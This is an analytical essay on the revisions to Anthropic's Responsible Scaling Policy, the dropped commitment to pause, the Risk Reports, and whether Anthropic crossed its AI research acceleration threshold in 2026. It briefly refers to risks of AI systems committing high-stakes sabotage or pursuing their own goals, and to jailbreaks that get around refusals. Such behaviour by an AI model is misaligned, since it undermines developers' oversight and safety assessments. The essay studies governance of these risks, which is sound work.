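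That last step follows from the decision rule whenever M is much larger than F. The proposal also guards against developers redrawing the line each time a model approaches it, which is a weakness of forward-looking policies. Someone writing in 2020 had no product to release and no reason to set the line just beyond the latest model.

The main objection is that nobody made these promises. Anyone reconstructing them already knows what models have done since, and can easily pick conditions that models have or have not met. People have also learned things since 2020, so a lie told by a model in a contrived test may now be weaker evidence of an approaching catastrophe than it would have seemed then. A developer that ignored this would be discarding information. The decision rule gives developers a way to separate learning from rationalisation. New evidence about what a behaviour means is a good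 reason to change p. If a pause has become expensive, that is a reason to change F, but a developer that relies on it should say so openly instead of reporting that the danger has shrunk.

The restart condition is also weak because the proposal doesn't specify which AI safety researchers have to agree, or how closely. They disagree about a lot, so a pause might never end. A more workable version would use promises that companies have already published. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold of 50 percent on a list of autonomy tasks. The company could report how each new model does against that threshold. Where it no longer acts on the result, it could explain what it has since learned that justifies the change.

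## Why did Anthropic replace its commitment to pause?

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. By early 2026, its leaders also thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need safeguards within two years that it could not build in time. The commitment was therefore likely to become very burdensome, which could also explain the change. Both explanations can be true, and judging between them requires knowing exactly what Anthropic had promised.

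### The promise in versions 1 and 2

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, centered on a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if safeguards fell behind. The promise appeared in bold type on the second page. In a statement welcoming the British government's interest, Anthropic described the policy's commitments as protocols that "we are unilaterally adopting". But Anthropic wrote in the policy's opening lines that the framework "will evolve over time", so both sides in the later dispute can quote the original text.

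One of the policy's triggers was a model passing half of a list of autonomy tasks, and IAPS notes that one success in ten attempts counted as passing a task. Version 2, in October 2024, turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but the stricter ASL-3 standard would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic explained that abilities at the original threshold did not require ASL-3. The company may have been right, but the change replaced a nearly automatic response with a mandatory review.

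Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new rule was stricter in that a model no longer passed simply by scoring below a set mark. But it was harder for outsiders to check, because nobody could know in advance which results would count against a model, and Anthropic itself decided whether its case was good enough.

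Anthropic kept the promise itself in 2024, when *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described the new approach as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Version 2 did, however, broaden the circumstances in which Anthropic could loosen its restrictions. Version 1 had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. According to GovAI, a footnote in version 2 extended it to any case in which another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. From October 2024, the commitment therefore depended on what rivals did, but the exception applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to.

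Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, saying the commitment added unnecessary complexity. In May, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that an attacker was more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard. After these changes, Anthropic still introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

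### What version 3 requires

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. A table lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. For each threshold, one column describes what Anthropic intends to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another describes what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

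For known weapons, Anthropic's own plan nearly matches the industry recommendation. The company will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the industry standard. For automated research, the two differ widely. The industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, whether through users backed by leading states, malicious employees or the model's own actions. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep centralised logs of all critical AI development, test the model's behaviour systematically, and attack its own safeguards in-house, finding more weaknesses than its outside bug hunters do. It adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

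Anthropic could therefore finish everything on its own list and go ahead with a model that falls short of the industry recommendation. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic lists much of the planned work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them.

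The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold and whether it thinks it meets the industry recommendation, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If its case for going ahead depends partly on the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must also compare itself with those companies and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

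The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to train or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed. No finding in a Risk Report obliges the two officers to stop. GovAI says it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it describes as unilateral.

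The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to rule out. Under version 2, if a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Little information was lost, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the company no longer had to make an affirmative case at the old threshold.

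### When Anthropic still has to delay

A duty to delay survives in Appendix A, which makes commitments that depend on competitors. It describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | Must it delay? | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
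| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Yes, if it reduces risk less than they do | It matches or exceeds them |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily | – |

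To show that it is in the lead, Anthropic would have to know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are. Public benchmarks help only a little, because a company may use a stronger unreleased model internally for months. Better evidence might come from an outside body that tests every developer's internal models, or from rivals disclosing their own results. Even then, the duty to delay would last only about as long as the lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and its competitors keep working, the duty ends in about four months, whether or not the model is any safer.

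The scenario with careful competitors requires evidence about all of them, so it doesn't apply if even one competitor is secretive. Anthropic would need to see each competitor's safety argument and have some reason to believe it, such as a review by experts with access to confidential material. Anthropic describes its own use of such reviews as an experiment and says there are no well-established organisations to carry them out. It also accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

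Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation the company says it is preparing for and considers likely. The appendix also shifts the burden of proof, because doubt about competitors leaves Anthropic free to continue, whereas under version 2 doubt about a model's abilities led to stronger safeguards.

Both duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. A model that could help a well-funded team build a new kind of pandemic weapon would trigger neither duty unless it also crossed that threshold.

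Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, modestly defends the appendix in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says these commitments signal intentions but don't seriously try to solve the coordination problem, and he rates both their benefits and their drawbacks as low. He rejected a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that competitors were taking a given precaution, because it could force a costly pause that nobody thought wise. But he expects the commitments to matter if every leading company approaches safety as Anthropic does and publishes its evidence.

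### Changes since February 2026

In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic responded to readers who had asked whether it might still pause in other circumstances. It said that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it considers them appropriate, and that this was already true under version 3.0. In Appendix A, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no scenario applied. The new wording is a useful statement of intent, but any company is free to pause, and Anthropic did not specify a condition, a deadline or a person who must act.

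Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Previously, the policy required a review only if the report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted the public version so heavily that readers could not properly judge its conclusions. This is probably the most significant tightening since the rewrite, because a body other than management can now initiate a review.

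The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. A model now crosses the AI research threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress is running at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors held overall progress steady, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. This narrows the conditions under which Appendix A can require a delay.

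Version 3.4 also narrowed who must receive an unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. In return, Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version.

### Do Anthropic's reasons hold up?

Anthropic argued that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. This alone is a weak reason to drop a commitment to pause, since version 2 of its policy already dealt with ambiguity by requiring safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Karnofsky makes a stronger argument from the same facts, which is that a company will probably lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. If it paused then, he expects it would "look deluded and over-alarmist", while competitors found it easier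 to raise money and recruit.

GovAI expects a different reaction, arguing that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted others to act. No company has tried it, so both views are predictions. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances and has written a private document about what those might be, but he has very little confidence that he could turn them into reliable rules. Still, publishing the document would let outsiders see how far Anthropic's thinking is from a usable trigger, without committing the company to anything.

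Anthropic's complaint about governments is largely fair. The company reports that safety discussions have gained little traction at the US federal level. But Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not new, so they do not explain why the change came in 2026. He attributes the change mainly to design flaws in the old policy. Political will also depends partly on what leading AI companies tell politicians and the public. GovAI argues that if regulation is the only solution to the collective problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it has.

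Anthropic's argument about safeguards mixes two levels of security. RAND judged its level 5 impossible for now, but Anthropic itself recommends roughly level 4 for automated research, and RAND's judgment about level 5 doesn't show that level 4 is impossible. Karnofsky makes a more precise claim. He sees no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

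If he is right, the old commitment was about to require a pause in the situation it was written for, when safeguards fall behind. Anthropic therefore needs a separate argument that a pause would do harm. To its credit, it rejected the easier course of defining the next safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, because it concluded that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The whole change depends on the remaining argument, which is about competitors. Anthropic wrote that if it stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic was raising its estimate of F, the harm from a false trigger, to include its own lost influence. The argument is plausible if Anthropic is substantially more careful than the companies that would take its place,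 and if its continued presence does not make them go faster. The second condition is hard to verify, because rivals also try to catch up with a company at the frontier. A developer that matches a reckless competitor's pace may also end up skipping the same precautions.

Version 2 already addressed this problem with an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival moved ahead without them. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed that exception, but decided against it because staff would have been following a different plan from the written one in their daily work. Other developers would also have learned from a last-moment use of the exception that they could scrap inconvenient commitments. GovAI adds that the exception gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. These are good reasons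 to rewrite the exception, but they do not explain why Anthropic should be free to cross a threshold first.

Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is that the commitment to pause could bias the company's own judgement. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would force a slowdown that could be extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but his account is rare inside evidence of a problem that affects every trigger of this kind, which is that people are less likely to reach a finding the more it would harm them.

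Anthropic responded by removing most of the burden that came with finding a model highly capable. It could instead have kept the burden and let someone else make the finding, such as an outside reviewer with full access. Karnofsky objects to relying on outsiders now on practical grounds, because few organisations have the expertise and are also free of ties to Anthropic or its staff. The rewritten policy still leaves some pressure in place, since Anthropic may have to delay under Appendix A if it declares a model highly capable.

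### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Much of the anger concerned what Anthropic's employees had told people about the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the evidence. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers.

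Hubinger has since replied that he was describing where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. His reply fits the wording of his original comment. But he had also pointed to Anthropic's commitment to define, by the time it reached ASL-3, the conditions for halting beyond that level. This closely resembles the commitment the company dropped in March 2025. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks that critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But he concedes that Anthropic and many of its staff presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3 reflects, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky agrees that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

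Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that Anthropic used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment, but says the aim on regulation was to show that such commitments worked so that governments would adopt them. METR stated the same aim in 2023, but neither side offers much evidence about whether the voluntary commitments delayed stricter rules.

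Ó hÉigeartaigh's other objection is that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when it is hard to keep. A promise to pause is of little use to the public if the developer drops it once a pause looks likely. Karnofsky replies that changing the policy was far from easy and took a year of effort after he began pushing for the new version in February 2025. He also thinks that companies will make bad decisions if critics treat every loosening as dishonourable, and he asks people to judge the changes on their merits.

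The length of the process shows that the old wording caused friction. It also means that while a senior adviser was arguing internally against the policy's central promise, Anthropic published two revisions, in March and May 2025, that described the promise in the same terms as before. Thomas says there was no single moment when the company decided to abandon the promise, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. But Anthropic could have told readers that the commitment was under review.

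No regulator or court enforced the promise to pause. As Mowshowitz points out, people's anger at a broken commitment enforced it. If the public judged changes only on their merits, as Karnofsky asks, and stopped penalising companies for withdrawing such promises, it would also lose its main means of holding them to the next one.

Anthropic's policy had always allowed amendments, and the company used that process to withdraw its promise before the situation the promise covered had arisen. It did not secretly train a prohibited model while claiming to be bound by the policy. But Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise, then withdrew it because it expected to face the situation it covered. It seems fair to say that Anthropic broke a promise to those people, even if it breached no clause of the policy. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should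 be held accountable for having published it.

Some observers had never expected the promise to hold. GovAI was less concerned than others partly because it already thought a pause unlikely. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 its estimated probability was near zero. Karnofsky does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of METR's original project.

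### Are the new reports a fair exchange?

GovAI first reacted negatively to version 3 but viewed it more favourably after closer study, mainly because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. No other frontier company gave such a structured explanation for going ahead, or regularly reported on models it used only internally. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest than assessments under the old policy, since the people writing them no longer have to reach a particular conclusion to avoid a shutdown. A frank report that a model is dangerous would be more useful to governments and other developers than a doubtful finding that it is just below a threshold.

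However, Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. GovAI also doubts that a report describing an unacceptable risk and giving reasons to release the model anyway would cause anything like the reaction to a pause. METR's Chris Painter liked the emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

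The Roadmap may also not motivate staff as well as the threat of a pause did. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting many teams to cooperate on protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. He thinks they cooperated mostly because the goal was public and senior leaders backed it, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still be effective. He compares staff to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. By April, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals: it had launched its security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are the easier parts of such a plan, so meeting them is only weak evidence that he is right.

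GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have kept more firm commitments with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have forced the company to fall behind its competitors, so the argument against pausing while others continue does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

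## Did Anthropic cross its AI research threshold in 2026?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. METR, which had just spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The threshold is also set at twice as fast, so the answer depends on small choices about how to measure progress.

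### The two tests in the July policy

Anthropic's July 2026 policy treats AI research as a danger of its own because AI that speeds up this research could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly. In principle, the threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic looks only at AI research, which suits its models' current strengths and is easier to assess.

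Anthropic crosses its threshold if it meets either a replacement test or a pace test. It meets the replacement test if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that, according to the system card described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

The pace test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double the earlier rate. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it actually saw without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater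 acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic doesn't set a specific level of confidence for any of this. It has to observe or expect a doubling, but it needs only a plausible case for what caused it.

### Why doubling productivity is not enough

A company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall far short of doubling its pace of progress. Anthropic illustrates the pace test with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, raising effective compute ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean making two such years of progress in one year, which would raise effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9).

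AI that helps researchers improve algorithms does not by itself supply more chips. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81-fold combined gain needed to double the overall pace (3 × 27 = 81). A 27-fold gain is three successive threefold gains, so algorithmic progress has to run at three times its old speed. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a similar figure of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

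Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up their discoveries by the same factor. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, researchers must do 4 times as much work to double the speed of algorithmic progress, and 9 times as much to triple it. These multiples then keep rising, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's very rough guess is that by autumn 2026 Anthropic's researchers needed a tenfold speed-up to keep overall progress at twice its old pace. A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is a much larger gain than each would get from nine extra colleagues.

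Under the same formula, doubling productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. If computing power kept growing as before, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

Most of the readily available evidence is about productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have made researchers more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, a productivity multiplier just above 2 would leave Anthropic well short of the threshold.

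In October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Under the formula, that gives an overall pace about 2.2 times the old one, which would cross the threshold. However, the formula is deliberately simple, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

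### The assessments from February to August

Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's AI research threshold had two levels, introduced in March 2025. The lower level covered models that could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one covered models that could dramatically speed up scaling. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower level, based on assessments it called "more subjective than we would like". It had described the same difficulty when it released Claude Opus 4.5. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had promised to report on sabotage risk for every clearly stronger model.

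Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR reviewed that argument and found the evidence inadequate. It thought the survey of Anthropic's staff showed little about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

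METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could replace researchers. The autumn dispute was entirely about this possibility. METR asked for more leading indicators, which are evidence that appears before faster progress shows up in finished models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

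METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report alone. More evidence had become available since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

The August Risk Report covered models up to 15 July and did use leading indicators. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that these indicated an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had causes other than AI, but believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining it. Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident of this than before.

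The private version put the figure closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

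The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure AI progress to within 2 percent, and a reader who saw only "less than a factor of 2" could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

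METR calls this an early-warning threshold, so a plausible crossing is serious. Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, which would have been very difficult after a plausible crossing. Under version 3, Anthropic could record its doubts and continue.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review came out alongside its much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could turn down individual requests,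 and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it access to their models and free usage, and in this case most of that usage went to analysing the data.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that earlier pace.

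Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR fitted one trend to the scores up to October 2025 and another to later scores.

| Analysis of AECI scores | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
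| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty varies from task to task. Other assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

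From the public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and not a lasting change in the trend. Adding newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. It also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR knew when each model became available to most Anthropic staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

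METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

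METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and list the kinds of evidence affected, which included forecasts of future models' results. Mowshowitz thinks the published analysis is only the part of a stronger case that METR was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

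### Does a twofold acceleration cross the threshold?

On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, though she had not seen the unredacted report. The policy's threshold is a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR's central estimate is a doubling, and METR believes that AI is responsible for most of it. But Cotra's argument leaves out some details of the policy that make the test harder to meet.

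METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline for the past year, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow spell before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, the slope of one of its trend lines rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86, with the break at the release of Opus 4.5. If some earlier run of three generations had gained 18 points a year, the recent pace would be only 1.6 times as fast as that run.

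A change in how companies build models can also shift the baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures. The data fitted best with separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Automated research may have played no part in this, yet a baseline drawn only from the reasoning-model period would be considerably higher than one starting in March 2024. However, AI was already giving researchers some help by 2025. If that help was significant, the baseline includes some of the effect Anthropic is trying to measure, and the true acceleration is larger than it appears.

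METR's figure for AI's share creates another difficulty, because the policy also compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Other factors alone would then have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level. The current pace is about 1.7 times that, short of the required doubling. With AI's share at 80 percent, the overall pace would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old one to pass this part of the test. The 80 percent is a guess, and Anthropic may have a looser comparison in mind. But if METR's two central figures are right and the clause is read literally, Anthropic had not yet observed the required doubling.

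METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, which are easy to score, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Progress on open-ended work could be slower.

The first rival explanation outsiders raised was computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have stood out because Anthropic had trained an unusually large model, in which case progress could slow again, but found no reliable figures to check this. METR had the figures and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, which is probably the most valuable result of its access.

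On the public evidence, Cotra's reading is defensible, but she is too confident about what anyone had observed by October. Her case is much stronger on what Anthropic expects, which the policy also allows it to rely on. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. If the pace was already close to double and still increasing, it would soon pass the test on a stricter baseline too.

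### Three versions of a share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to disclose risks to investors in its prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph from that prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
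| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past recognised an acceleration only afterwards |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In October, Anthropic presented late recognition as something that might happen, and a week later, on 2 November, it acknowledged that it already had. Much of its evidence came from what it called "lagging indicators". For example, the company can measure a model's benchmark score only after doing the research and training the model, so by the time scores show a faster trend, that research is months old. OpenAI's fivefold threshold has the same weakness to a greater degree.

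Anthropic avoided part of this problem by allowing itself to act on expectations. In the second amendment, it said its determination was based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. It was still assessing the data. It did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

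The amendment also dropped a sentence in which Anthropic said it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Without that sentence, investors could no longer tell whether Anthropic thought an unreleased model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have removed it simply because it read oddly beside the new determination.

Disclosing the determination in a prospectus may have affected its wording. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to declare a threshold met sooner. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the most recent dated entry was still the August Risk Report. Someone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the determination.

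### How the company can meet a threshold that its newest model does not

The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company. Even if Mythos 5.2 fails the replacement test and has not by itself doubled the pace of research, Anthropic can still expect the pace to double once it also uses later models.

Suppose progress is running at 1.8 times the baseline with the current model, and Anthropic expects the next model to raise this to 2.3. Expecting a doubling is enough under the July wording, even though Anthropic has not observed one and no existing model has caused one.

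Writing the test this way makes sense for an early warning, because a company that expects to cross a dangerous line in three months should begin preparing now. But it causes a problem for duties that the policy attaches to individual models. The duty to obtain an outside review and the duties to delay in Appendix A apply only to "highly capable" models, which have to cross the AI research threshold themselves. If Anthropic has met the threshold on expectations alone, there may be no highly capable model yet, and those duties may not apply to anything.

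Anthropic also writes in the policy that the threshold "is intended to reflect" its definition of highly capable models, which suggests Anthropic expected its own position and the model's to change together. They did not, and the policy has no rule for that case.

### What the policy required after 10 November

Meeting the threshold required very little of Anthropic straight away. According to a footnote to the table of thresholds, the column on Anthropic's own plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Most of the work on automated research is in the non-binding Roadmap, and Anthropic was supposed to be doing it anyway. Meeting the threshold therefore set no new deadline for finishing any of it.

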